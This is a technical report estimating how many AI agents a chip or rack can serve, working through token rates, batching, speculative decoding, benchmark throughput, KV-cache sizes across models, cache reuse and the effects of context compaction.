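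Some reports of rapid growth in token use reflect an increase in the number of agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median research employee's output tokens rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. A single agent could not account for that increase, because its ceiling is 180,000 tokens an hour. People ran more agents for longer, and by June the top 1% of daily users across the company regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day.

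The same distinction applies to parallel attempts. Five agents trying the same task use five times the tokens, but they also use five times the agent-hours, which the exchange rate already accounts for.

Subagents are easier to miscount. They made 37% of the requests in the earlier AgentX build. Dividing all of the tokens by the number of main agents gives too high a rate per agent, and counting only the main agents' tokens leaves out the subagents' requests. Subagents also tend to start with a new context, so the server has to prefill more of their input.

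Compaction reduces the number of input tokens per step. When a context approaches the model's limit, the agent replaces the history with a short summary. Codex has a lower limit than Claude Code and compacts more often, in 18.4% of sessions compared with 4.5%. Partly as a result, its average step in the SyFI data has 125,000 input tokens, compared with 226,000 for Claude. An operator short of chips could force compaction earlier, but the summary might leave out something the agent needs later.

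Managing context well can also improve an agent's work. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and compact its context. The model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens. This reduces the tokens needed per task but not necessarily the tokens used per hour, since an agent that finishes sooner can start on something else. In the chip calculation, it mostly lowers the exchange rate.

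Unattended agents should also need less fresh input. Zhu and colleagues calculate that only 19% of the fresh input in the Washington data was text the model had not processed before. The rest was mostly either old context that the server had dropped from its cache, often while a person was reading or typing, or the model's own output sent back to it. Steps that follow a tool result, with no person involved, average about 3,600 tokens of fresh input in the later release, compared with 7,500 for all steps. At 130 steps an hour, an agent that never waited for a person would need about 500,000 tokens of fresh input an hour, half the working figure.

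### Whether research looks like coding

All of these rates come from people who were mostly writing software. The Washington data are the closest to research because they come from a computer systems laboratory whose members used agents to build systems, test them and analyse the results. SemiAnalysis staff also used agents for market research and spreadsheets. At OpenAI, writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest use of agents' tokens in January 2026 and kept growing through August, although technical help and monitoring training runs also grew notably. The coding rates are probably a fair guide to most of what agents now do in AI research.

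These figures fit less well at two extremes. At one, an agent working on a theoretical problem may reason for a long time between tool calls. Its output would approach the ceiling of 180,000 tokens an hour, and its input would fall because it sends few requests.

An agent that checks a training run every ten minutes with a context of 150,000 tokens makes six requests an hour. It writes perhaps 3,000 tokens and takes in 900,000, less than a twentieth of what an agent that works without pause takes in. How much chip time this saves depends on whether the server keeps the context cached between checks. In the Washington data, servers began to drop contexts after about five minutes without a request and had dropped nearly all of them after an hour. If the server drops the context between checks, all 900,000 tokens become fresh input, and the agent needs nearly as much prefill as one that works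 without pause.

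## Batch size, speed and the tokens a chip can produce

The number of tokens a chip produces per second depends on how many agents share it. In benchmarks of one model on one kind of chip, output per chip varied more than fiftyfold with the number of users. Simple arithmetic explains most of that variation, and Epoch AI has published the full calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack of 72 chips.

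### The time one pass takes

During a forward pass the chips do arithmetic and move data, and the two largely overlap, because a chip can load the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer. Epoch AI therefore takes the time for a stage to be the longer of the two:

Time = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The batch size, *B*, is the number of agents whose tokens the rack processes together. Each agent sends a request with 8,000 input tokens and receives 1,000 output tokens. In prefill, the two times are:

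Compute time = *B* × input length × (weight operations per token ÷ 4-bit speed + attention operations per token ÷ 8-bit speed)

Weight operations per token = 2 × active parameters

Attention operations per token = 2 × (*d*ₖ + *d*ᵥ) × context length × heads × layers

Data time = (size of weights + *B* × size of one KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

Here *d*ₖ and *d*ᵥ are the lengths of the key and value vectors, and heads are the units that compute attention in parallel within each layer. Attention has its own term because it runs at a higher precision than the rest of the model, and chips are slower at higher precision.

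Running one token through Kimi K2.6's weights takes 64 billion operations, so an input of 8,000 tokens takes 5.1 × 10^14. The rack performs 720 × 10^15 four-bit operations a second, so it finishes these in 0.7 milliseconds, and attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. Reading the 500 gigabytes of weights at 576 terabytes a second takes 0.87 milliseconds, however many requests are in the batch. Writing the KV cache to memory adds 0.0005 milliseconds per request. Prefill for 100 requests therefore takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and less than 1 millisecond of data movement.

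In decode the balance is reversed, because every pass involves reading the weights and each agent's cache of about 280 megabytes:

Data time per pass = (500 GB + *B* × 280 MB) ÷ 576 TB/s = 0.87 + 0.0005*B* milliseconds

Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, so the data movement takes about 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. The arithmetic always takes less time, at most 0.5*B* milliseconds.

Batching helps because the 868 milliseconds are the same for any batch, so each extra agent adds only the time needed to read its own cache. With 100 agents, the rack takes 918 milliseconds to write 100,000 tokens. With 870 agents, it takes 1,303 milliseconds to write 870,000 tokens, which is almost nine times the output in 42% more time.

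### Chunked prefill and the largest useful batch

If the rack finished all its prefill before starting to decode, a batch would take about 868 + 1.5*B* milliseconds. The memory bandwidth would go mostly unused during prefill, and most of the arithmetic capacity would go unused during decode. Servers avoid this waste with chunked prefill. They cut the input of newly arrived requests into pieces and process one piece alongside each decode pass, so that arithmetic for some agents overlaps with data movement for others. The time for a batch then becomes:

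Batch time = the larger of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds

The two expressions are equal at about 870 agents. At that size, chunked prefill cuts the batch time from 2.2 seconds to 1.3, which raises throughput by two thirds. The gain is smaller at other sizes (11% for 100 agents and 12% for 5,000) because one of the two resources is then almost the only bottleneck.

Above 870 agents, a larger batch no longer increases total output, which stays at about 670,000 tokens a second. Each additional agent needs another 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, so every agent receives its tokens more slowly.

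Longer inputs lower this limit because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length. At 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI puts the crossover at about 130 agents, which implies about 8 milliseconds of arithmetic per request. That is more than five times as much arithmetic as before, for about three times the input.

Dwarkesh's *Reiner Pope*, a podcast lecture by the head of the chip start-up MatX, gives another rule, which sets the largest useful batch at about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. Pope takes the ratio as 8 for DeepSeek's models, which gives 2,000 to 3,000 agents. For Kimi K2.6 the ratio is 31, which gives more than 9,000. This limit is much higher than 870 because the rule counts only the arithmetic that decode does with the weights, leaving out prefill and attention. The rule suits servers that run prefill on separate chips instead of using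 chunked prefill. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports that, in tests of such a server, throughput per chip rose up to 2,048 simultaneous requests and was flat from there to 4,096.

Sharing chips between prefill and decode slows agents down when they send long inputs at irregular times. Quilici and colleagues describe servers that kept putting new prefill work ahead of agents that were partway through writing. Forcing the server to run some decode passes between prefills raised output by 141%, but it also raised the median wait for a response to begin from 36.5 seconds to 59. The average step in the Washington data takes about 28 seconds in total, so an agent on that server would lose more time waiting for its first token than it could gain from faster writing.

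### Speculative decoding

Servers can also get more than one token from each reading of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one. This check ensures that the output has the same statistical distribution as text the main model generates alone, so quality doesn't suffer.

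Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the average number of tokens per pass. If the main model accepts each guess with probability *α* and the draft model makes *γ* guesses, the average is:

Tokens per pass = (1 − *α*^*γ*) ÷ (1 − *α*)

With four guesses and an 80% acceptance rate, this is just under 3. Erdil measured acceptance rates between 70% and 90% for pairs of Meta's open Llama models.

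Epoch AI likewise assumes that speculative decoding triples decode speed at a given batch size. Total throughput rises less, by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill. The cloud company Lambda reports a similar gain for Kimi K2.6 on eight Nvidia B200s, where speculative decoding raised generation speed by 60–90%.

The technique uses spare arithmetic capacity because the main model must process every guess, including those it rejects. It therefore helps most when the batch is small, and it does not increase the total output of a rack whose batch is already full.

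### What real servers achieve

These formulas assume that the chips always run at their advertised speeds and exchange data with each other instantly. Epoch AI compared the predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6, and found that the predictions overestimated throughput by a factor of five on average. It then fitted three corrections to the data: the chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed, they achieve 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and each pass has a fixed overhead of 5 milliseconds.

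The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for data moving between chips. The fixed overhead of five milliseconds is also plausible. According to SemiAnalysis, one pass through Kimi K2.5 requires about 120 exchanges of data among the chips. That works out to about 42 microseconds per exchange, and Erdil says even small exchanges can take tens of microseconds.

With these corrections, Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack can write 400,000 tokens a second, or about 5,600 per chip, while giving each user at least 35. Putting the same corrections into the formula for batch time, with three tokens per pass from speculative decoding, gives:

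Seconds per 1,000 tokens = 1.67 + the larger of 0.0023*B* and 0.96 + 0.0006*B*

The 1.67 seconds are the fixed overhead of 333 passes. At 35 tokens a second, an agent takes 28.6 seconds to write 1,000 tokens. That allows a batch of about 11,700 agents, which together produce 410,000 tokens a second, in line with the published figure. Solving for *B* at other speeds gives the number of agents that can write at once.

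The table compares these results with SemiAnalysis measurements of the same hardware. The first measured row comes from an April 2026 run without speculative decoding, at 36 tokens a second. The measured rates appear to count both input and output tokens. If they counted output alone, the highest would be 905,000 tokens a second for a full rack, more than the arithmetic allows even at peak speed. Since a ninth of the tokens in these tests are output, the table divides the measured rates by nine and scales them to 72 chips.

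| Tokens per second for each agent | Agents writing at once, formula | Output per second, formula | Agents writing at once, measured | Output per second, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 11,700 | 410,000 | 2,800 | 100,000 |
| 64 | 6,000 | 390,000 | 1,100 | 72,000 |
| 103 | 3,500 | 360,000 | 120 | 12,000 |
| 141 | 2,400 | 330,000 | 40 | 5,900 |

The formula is about four times too optimistic for slow agents and more than fifty times too optimistic for the fastest. Much of the error comes from spreading a single copy of the model over all 72 chips. In the April tests, every result above 70 tokens a second came from a group of only four decode chips, each of which had to read a quarter of the weights needed for every pass. The formula also fixes the overhead at 5 milliseconds, however many chips have to communicate.

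Software versions and settings can evidently change a chip's measured output by a factor of two. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, a ranking from August 2026, gives the GB200 only 4,594 tokens a second per chip at 50 tokens a second per user. That is about half of what the table's source reports at the higher speed of 64. It corresponds to about 37,000 output tokens a second for a rack.

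For agents that write at about 35 tokens a second, 100,000 to 400,000 output tokens a second per rack seems a reasonable range. Benchmarks have reached the low end, and the high end depends on a full-rack set-up larger than any in the data Epoch AI used. For agents that write at 100 tokens a second or more, the benchmark measurements are the better guide.

A rack can run more agents than are writing at any moment. At the working average of 22 tokens a second per agent, it could run between 4,500 and 18,000 agents, or roughly 60 to 250 per chip. The 2,000 agents needed to match 1,000 researchers at an exchange rate of 10 would write about 44,000 tokens a second, less than half of what one rack has achieved in tests.

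Those numbers apply to contexts of 8,000 tokens. The benchmark's ratio of eight input tokens to one output token is fairly close to that of agents, which use about 12 fresh input tokens per output token, or about 6 if nobody interrupts them. But an agent's full context is around 150,000 tokens, and the chips have to compute attention over all of it for every token they process.

Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world could together produce 20 billion output tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. The fortyfold drop would be smaller for agents, because the estimate assumes that each request starts a new conversation and the whole input is processed afresh, whereas agents reuse nearly all of it. Quilici and colleagues replayed real agent sessions and ran 384 at once on eight Nvidia B300s, or 48 per chip, using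 DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.5 times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.6.

### Why one agent cannot write arbitrarily fast

If reading the weights takes most of the time, spreading them over more chips should make each agent faster, since every chip then reads less. Erdil explains why this works only up to a point. The chips that share a layer must combine their partial results before the next calculation can start, and this takes longer as more chips take part. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the time to write one token on *N* chips is:

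Time per token = layers × 4 × *t* × 2(√*N* − 1) + size of weights ÷ (*N* × memory bandwidth)

The 4 is the number of times per layer that the chips must combine results, and *t* is the time a message takes to pass from one chip to the next, about one microsecond. The square root appears because the most efficient way to divide the work involves only about √*N* chips in each exchange. As *N* grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks.

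Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. On 8 H100s, each token takes 5.3 milliseconds for reading the weights and 1.2 for communication between chips, which gives a speed of about 155 tokens a second. On 26 chips, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and communication 2.6, and the speed reaches its maximum of 234 tokens a second. Adding more H100s beyond that lowers the speed. On 100 chips, reading takes only 0.4 milliseconds but communication takes 5.8, and the speed drops to 162.

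As a rule of thumb, Erdil finds that the top speed of a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, falls with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20% for short contexts, because communication takes as long as before.

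In this simplified model, running at the maximum speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest service. Erdil calls that unrealistic. Chips can send each other only so much data per second, and larger batches require them to send more, so a fast server also has to keep its batches small. The full model, which includes this limit, has a much steeper trade-off between speed and cost, as do the measurements in the table. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, the full model gives a maximum of 215 tokens a second for a single user. A more economical set-up serves 247 users at 116 tokens a second each on 54 H100s, or fewer than five users per chip.

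These ceilings hold for H100s running Nvidia's standard communication software, and engineers have since raised them. gmagazine reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi serves a trillion-parameter model at more than 1,000 tokens a second on ordinary GPUs, using fast software from a group called TileRT. NVIDIA cites a test in which special hardware reached a higher speed. Its Groq 3 LPX, a system of many linked chips, generated 3,431 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model.

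Such speeds don't make the chips more productive overall. SemiAnalysis notes that set-ups which reach hundreds of tokens a second per user can have unremarkable total throughput per chip. For this reason, vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used serving program, kept its usual decode software as the default when it added TileRT's as an option for users who need speed.

### When speed is worth its price

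Erdil estimated how much customers value speed from the prices and speeds on offer in 2024. If the value of a token is proportional to its speed raised to some power, these data imply a power of about 3. A customer with those preferences would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed. The fast modes that Dwarkesh mentions, at six times the price for 2.5 times the speed, are worth buying at a power of 2 or more. Many of these customers value speed because they are waiting at a screen. For work that divides cleanly among agents, the operator of an unattended fleet should want the most tokens per chip, at any speed.

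The main reason for a research project to pay for speed is that its steps depend on each other. Speed makes a large difference when the agent's thinking takes longer than the experiments. Suppose a project needs 100 experiments in sequence, and before each one an agent writes 20,000 tokens of analysis and code. That takes 6.7 minutes at 50 tokens a second and 1.7 minutes at 200. If each experiment runs for two minutes, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, the faster agent finishes the project in 6 hours and the slower one in 14. If each experiment runs for an hour, the times are 103 hours and 111, a saving of 7%.

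The choice also depends on how well research divides among many workers. Suppose a change of settings makes each agent work *v* times as fast and multiplies the rack's total output by *T*. The number of agents then changes by a factor of *T* ÷ *v*. With the parallelization exponent λ described earlier, the rate of progress changes by:

*v* × (*T* ÷ *v*)^λ = *v*^(1 − λ) × *T*^λ

If λ is 1, only total output matters. If λ is 0.7, fewer and faster agents have an advantage because they duplicate less of each other's work. According to the calibrated formula, going from 50 to 100 tokens a second reduces the rack's output by 9%. With λ at 0.7, agents that never wait for tools work twice as fast (*v* = 2), and progress rises by 15%. For agents with the tool times in the Washington data, doubling the writing speed makes each step only 1.25 times as fast, so progress is almost unchanged.

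The measured figures are much less favourable to speed. Going from 64 to 103 tokens a second cuts total output by 83%, so progress falls by about two thirds even for agents that never wait. On current evidence, a project with few chips should run its agents at moderate speed, even though sequential work will take longer. It could still reserve a few chips to speed up agents whose results all the others are waiting for. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes how a main agent may pause until several subagents report back. Only the subagent that would finish last then needs to run faster.

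Slowing the agents further, from 35 tokens a second to 10, raises the rack's total output by only 4% in the calibrated formula. The slower speed lets more agents share each read of the weights, but at 35 tokens a second the reading time per token is already negligible. The rest of the time goes to the arithmetic for each token, which slowing down doesn't reduce.

Memory sets a similar limit. Pope points out that servers typically start a new pass about every 20 milliseconds, which is roughly how long the chips need to read everything in their memory once. The GB200 rack needs 23 milliseconds at peak bandwidth. A longer interval would only give the chips time to reread the same data, so Pope doubts that companies could offer a slow mode at a much lower price. Unattended agents can tolerate slow output, but running them slowly would save few chips for the same amount of work.

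### Why small fleets use chips poorly

Everything so far assumes there are enough agents to fill a batch, but a small project may not have them. Dwarkesh's guest estimates that serving a model without batching can cost up to a thousand times as much per token, and that an efficient server has to produce about 128,000 tokens a second. That would take about 5,800 agents averaging 22 tokens a second each.

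Models like Kimi K2.6 soften the penalty for very small batches. Most of their weights belong to "experts", blocks of parameters of which each token uses only a few. SemiAnalysis gives the numbers for Kimi K2.5 as 8 experts out of 384 in each layer, apart from one that every token uses. If tokens choose experts at random, Erdil's formula gives the share that the chips must read for a batch of *B* agents:

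Share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*B*

Here *s*, the ratio of all experts to active ones, is 48 for this model. One agent needs 2% of the experts, 10 agents need 19%, and 100 agents need 88%. The first few agents therefore share very little of the reading.

In a fleet of 100 agents, about 41 would be writing at any moment, because writing takes up about 41% of their time. The weights would just fit on three GB200 chips but leave little room for anything else, so the practical minimum is four. The model would check about four guessed tokens per agent in each pass, so the batch would use nearly all the experts. With Epoch AI's corrections for efficiency and overhead, a pass would take about 57 milliseconds and yield three tokens per agent, or 53 tokens a second each.

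That is fast enough for the agents, but the four chips would write only about 540 tokens a second each, a tenth of the 5,600 per chip that Epoch AI estimates for a full rack. In the April measurements, a GB200 chip likewise processed a tenth as many tokens with 32 simultaneous requests as with 4,096. A project that used a large company's ratio of agents to chips to plan for 100 agents would underestimate the number of chips it needs by about a factor of ten.

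By the same arithmetic, doubling the fleet to 200 agents on the same four chips would lengthen each pass from 57 to 60 milliseconds, slowing every agent by only about 5%. A small project can use that spare capacity to have several agents attempt each task, which partly makes up for a poor success rate. It can keep adding agents with little slowdown until the chips run short of arithmetic capacity or the agents' contexts no longer fit in memory.

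## Long contexts and the memory they occupy

A typical agent's context is about 150,000 tokens long. At that length, the KV caches of the agents running on one rack can take up far more memory than the model's weights.

### The size of a cache

For each token in the context, every layer of the model stores a fixed number of values:

Cache per token = layers × stored values per layer × bytes per value

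For each token, Kimi K2.6 stores 576 values in each of its 61 layers. At 8 bits (one byte) per value, the cache takes 61 × 576 = 35,136 bytes, or about 35 KB, per token. The median AgentX request has 142,000 input tokens, so its cache takes about 5 GB. A context of a million tokens would take 35 GB.

With one copy of the weights loaded, the 13.4 TB of HBM in a GB200 rack has room for about 2,580 caches of 5 GB each, or 36 per chip. Smaller groups of chips hold fewer caches per chip because the weights take up a larger share of their memory. A group of eight holds 25 per chip, and a group of four holds 12. These are upper limits, since servers also need memory for intermediate results. The fleet of 100 agents in the previous section would not fit on its four chips with contexts this long, because its caches would need 500 GB in total and the weights another 500 GB, which is more than five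 chips can hold.

Long contexts also slow each agent down, because reading 100 caches of 5 GB takes as long as reading all the weights. If the rack's memory is full and 41% of the agents are writing, each pass moves about 5.8 TB. With Epoch AI's corrections for bandwidth and overhead, a pass takes about 39 milliseconds, so an agent that gets three tokens per pass writes 78 tokens a second. With contexts of 8,000 tokens, the same number of agents would write about four times as fast.

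### Designs that shrink the cache

In the original form of attention, every head stores its own key and value for each token. *HBF Sucks?* (2026), a study of memory for AI servers, gives the general formula:

Cache size = 2 × tokens × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. A model with 61 layers and 64 heads of size 128 would need 1 MB per token at 8 bits per number. One 142,000-token context would then occupy 142 GB, most of the memory of a GB200 chip.

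Grouped-query attention reduces this by having several heads share one key and value. With 8 sets instead of 64, the cache shrinks to 125 KB per token. Latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, shrinks it further by storing one short vector per token, which all the heads share. The model can work out each head's keys and values from that vector. Kimi K2.6 uses this method, so it stores 576 values per layer for each token instead of 16,384. But Epoch AI estimates that latent attention roughly quadruples the attention operations for each token the model writes.

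Other designs store fewer entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek V4 Pro merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. About half of its 61 layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry, and the rest merge every 128. To preserve recent detail, each layer also keeps separate entries for the last 128 tokens, in a sliding window that does not grow with the context. An entry takes about 576 bytes, and the layers that merge 4 tokens also store a 64-byte index key with each entry. The total is roughly 5 KB per token, which agrees with DeepSeek's statement that, at a million tokens, the cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's.

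Recurrent layers summarise the context so far in a fixed-size block of numbers instead of storing an entry for each token. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model with such layers, the layer looks up what the block already holds under each new token's key and writes in only the difference between that and the token's value. Older information gradually fades. A model made only of recurrent layers could lose details from early in a long context, so designers mix them with ordinary attention. Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, has 69 recurrent layers and 24 layers whose cache grows with the context. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that a million-token context takes about 24 GB at 16 bits per value, assuming that each of those 24 layers stores 512 values per token.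 Below about 8,000 tokens, the fixed-size blocks take up more memory than the growing cache, so the design saves memory only on long contexts.

Layers can also share a cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports the smallest cache of these models, at 890 bytes per token. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much. Only 4 of the new model's 40 layers create entries for the whole context, and nearly all the others reuse them. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry and the fourth keeps one entry per token, so together they create an average of 2.5 entries per token. At about 4 bits per value, an entry and its index key take 356 bytes, so the cache takes 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token.

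| Model | Layers with a growing cache | Cache per token | Cache for 142,000 tokens | Contexts per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 of 61 | 35 KB | 5 GB | 20 |
| Kimi K3, at 8 bits | 24 of 93 | 12 KB | 2 GB | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61 of 61, merged | 5 KB | 0.7 GB | 140 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 4 of 40 | 0.9 KB | 0.13 GB | 790 |

The fortyfold range means nobody can infer a model's memory needs from its parameter count. Kimi K3 has almost three times as many parameters as K2.6 but needs less than half the memory per context. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish these details for their models, so estimates for the strongest agents have to use a figure from an open model.

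Sparse attention reduces reading and arithmetic but not storage. The model scores the stored entries with a small index and reads only the best matches, 1,024 for V4 Pro. LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026), from the group behind the serving program SGLang, notes that the whole cache normally has to stay in HBM for fast access. Any entry might be among the best matches for the next token. Newer software keeps the selected entries in HBM and moves the rest to the much larger and slower memory attached to the server's CPU. Only the index then keeps growing in HBM, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026). Designers also combine these methods. *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the documentation for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, says that mixing sparse and recurrent layers makes the model's cache 4.44 times smaller than that of GLM-5.3.

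### Reusing, moving and rebuilding a cache

A server can reuse a cache only up to the first token that has changed, because each entry depends on all the tokens before it. Editing one word of an agent's instructions therefore invalidates the cache from that word on. Agent loops mostly add to the end of the context, so most of the cache stays valid. *DualPath* (2026), a study of storage for agents' caches, reports that over 95% of each context was typically reusable in its traces. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the median for AgentX could in theory reach 99.2%. Without reuse, an agent at the working rate would need 21 million tokens of prefill an hour instead of 1 million.

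The saving depends on the cache still being there when the agent returns from a tool call. Agents spend more than half their time waiting for tools, so most of the caches in a full server belong to paused agents. *Hot-Cold Tiering of HBM and High Bandwidth Flash for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes how these caches accumulate and overflow HBM well before the server reaches its intended number of sessions.

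The server then has to evict some caches. If it deletes a cache, the agent has to wait for a full prefill on its next request. The server can instead copy the cache to ordinary memory and reload it later. Quilici and colleagues report that with ATOM, a serving program for AMD's chips, reloading a 32,000-token prefix took 0.32 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds to recompute it. Scaled in proportion, a 142,000-token context would take 1.4 seconds to reload and 11 seconds to recompute, or more because attention time grows faster than input length. In a separate test with DeepSeek V4 on vLLM, moving caches out and back raised output by 82% over recomputing them.

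Ordinary memory works best as a second tier when it is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the HBM set aside for caches. The server usually copies everything in HBM to the second tier, so a smaller tier would hold little that isn't already in HBM. Solid-state drives provide a third tier. DeepSeek keeps caches on drives for at least 72 hours, long enough for an agent to resume after a training run that lasts a day or two. To save space, V4.1-Flash doesn't store its sliding windows on the drives. It rebuilds them approximately from the last 128 tokens, which DeepSeek says has a negligible effect on quality.

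Mistakes in managing caches can waste most of a server's capacity. Quilici and colleagues describe a test of the MiniMax M3 model in which each chip kept its own caches and sessions sometimes returned to the wrong chip. The server reused 28.8% of its input when it could have reused 96%, so it prefilled about 18 times as much as necessary. ATOM at one point reused only 5.6% because it threw away matching caches whose sliding windows were missing, and a fix raised the figure to 96%. vLLM (2026) also found that sending each session back to the chip that held its cache worked better than spreading the load evenly. A project that runs its own servers needs staff or agents who can find faults like these. The fixes are in public software, so the task is easier than it was early in 2026.

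### How many sessions a chip has served

Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with 384 sessions on eight B300s, or 48 per chip. The server found 91% of the input in HBM and another 1.4% in ordinary memory. Eight B200s, which have a third less HBM, ran 196 sessions, or about 25 per chip, and the server found 73% of the input in HBM and nearly 20% in ordinary memory.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* attributes the difference to the size of the cache pool, which was about 43 million tokens on the B300s and 22 million on the B200s. Both groups reused about 92–93% of their input in total, so the larger memory saved little recomputation per request, but it let the chips serve twice as many sessions without fetching a fifth of their input from slower memory. The older H200 shows the limits of relying on slower memory. It has even less HBM, and SemiAnalysis found that its delays became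 unreasonable as the number of sessions rose.

These pools are much smaller than the design of V4 Pro would allow. Eight B300s have about 800 GB more HBM than eight B200s, and the extra memory held 21 million more tokens, or nearly 40 KB per token. The compressed cache needs only 5 KB per token. The server was probably also storing sliding-window entries for far more than the last 128 tokens, since keeping them for every token would add about 35 KB per token. Better software could close much of this gap, but an estimate for today's servers should not assume the theoretical size.

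The counts of 384 and 196 also come without a writing speed or a waiting time, and a server can accept more sessions by running each one more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports a peak throughput of 97,619 tokens a second for a B300, which appears to include reused input. Shared among 48 sessions, that is at most 7.3 million tokens an hour each, about a third of what an agent uses at the working rate. Part of the shortfall arises because the requests in these runs were shorter than usual and the recorded sessions include pauses to wait for people. The rest would be time that agents spent waiting for the server.

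vLLM's own AgentX results give the number of chips, the number of sessions and the speed together. The speeds in the table are ones that 90% of requests should match or exceed, and the throughput counts all input and output tokens. The last column divides the throughput by 5,900 tokens a second, the average for an agent that uses 21 million an hour.

| Model and chips | Sessions | Sessions per chip | Tokens per second for each session | Throughput per chip, tokens per second | Agents per chip at the working rate |
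|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 12 GB300s | 256 | 21 | 58 | 83,000 | 14 |
| MiniMax M3, 2 B300s | 24 | 12 | 74 | 70,000 | 12 |
| Kimi K3, 16 GB300s | 48 | 3 | 63 | 11,800 | 2 |

For V4 Pro, 14 agents per chip is a better planning figure than 48, because it is for agents that work at full pace. A chip can serve far fewer agents if each one has to run much faster. SemiAnalysis reports that a B300 running V4 Pro processes 87,616 tokens a second when each user gets 30 tokens a second, 71,955 at 50, and only 11,247 at 75. These rates are equivalent to 15, 12 and 2 agents per chip.

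These speeds leave out the wait before each response begins, which is still unknown. Quilici and colleagues expect a production service for agents to start 90% of its responses within 5 seconds. They regard anything over 5 to 10 seconds as barely a live service, though acceptable for agents that run for a very long time. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, has designed a test that finds the largest number of agents a system can sustain while meeting set requirements for both speed and wait. For V4 Pro at its slowest setting, the server must write 20 tokens a second for each agent and start 95% of responses within 10 seconds. Results of this kind would be the most useful input to an estimate of chips, because they would exclude agent counts that a system can reach only with long queues.

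### Why fresh input still loads the chips

At a 95% hit rate, the server still has to process 5% of the input. In a median request of 142,000 tokens, that is 7,100 tokens, or 16 times as many as the 444 the model writes in reply. A drop in the hit rate from 95% to 90% doubles the prefill.

Each fresh token also needs more computation in a long context, because the model attends to all of it. In Kimi K2.6, a token at the end of a 142,000-token context needs about 350 billion operations for attention, compared with 64 billion for the weights. The chips do the attention arithmetic at half the speed of the arithmetic for the weights. Such a token takes a GB200 rack about one microsecond, more than eight times the average for an 8,000-token request.

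If all of an agent's million fresh tokens an hour came at that depth, processing them would take the rack 1.7 seconds at Epoch AI's 65% efficiency. The rack could then handle prefill for about 2,200 agents, fewer than the 2,580 whose caches fit in its memory, and would have no arithmetic capacity left for writing. Unattended agents need about half as much fresh input, which would double the prefill limit. For Kimi K2.6, then, memory and prefill limit the rack to similar numbers of agents, so adding capacity for only one of them would not help much.

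The amount of fresh input also varies between requests. Most add a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, but a request from a new subagent, or one whose cache was evicted, can add tens of thousands. vLLM by default processes requests in order of arrival, so one long prefill could delay many agents with short ones. Limiting each request to 512 fresh tokens per pass raised total throughput for V4 Pro on B300s by up to 93% and made writing about 2.3 times as fast, but the long requests waited longer.

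Designers have started to reduce the computation that long contexts require. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each token it reads, because most input tokens pass through only the first half of its layers. Its attention is also efficient enough that going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the arithmetic for each token it writes by only a quarter. A model like this needs few extra chips to handle long contexts.

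### What compaction saves and may lose

Compacting earlier would also save memory. An agent that compacts its context to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 256,000 has an average context of 138,000 tokens. If it compacts at 100,000 instead, the average is 60,000, and 2.3 times as many agents fit in the same memory. Reading and attention arithmetic fall by a similar factor. Compaction takes little chip time, since the model only has to write a summary and the server only has to prefill the shortened context.

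The bigger drawback of compaction is that it loses information. At 1,750 new tokens per step and 130 steps an hour, the agent would compact its context about once an hour at the higher limit and nearly three times an hour at the lower one. A summary might omit the exact error message from a failed run, or the reason for rejecting an approach, and the agent may then repeat the work. This is a greater risk for research agents than for agents that fix one bug at a time, because a result may matter again days later. Research agents can reduce the risk by writing notes and logs to files and searching them when they need a detail.

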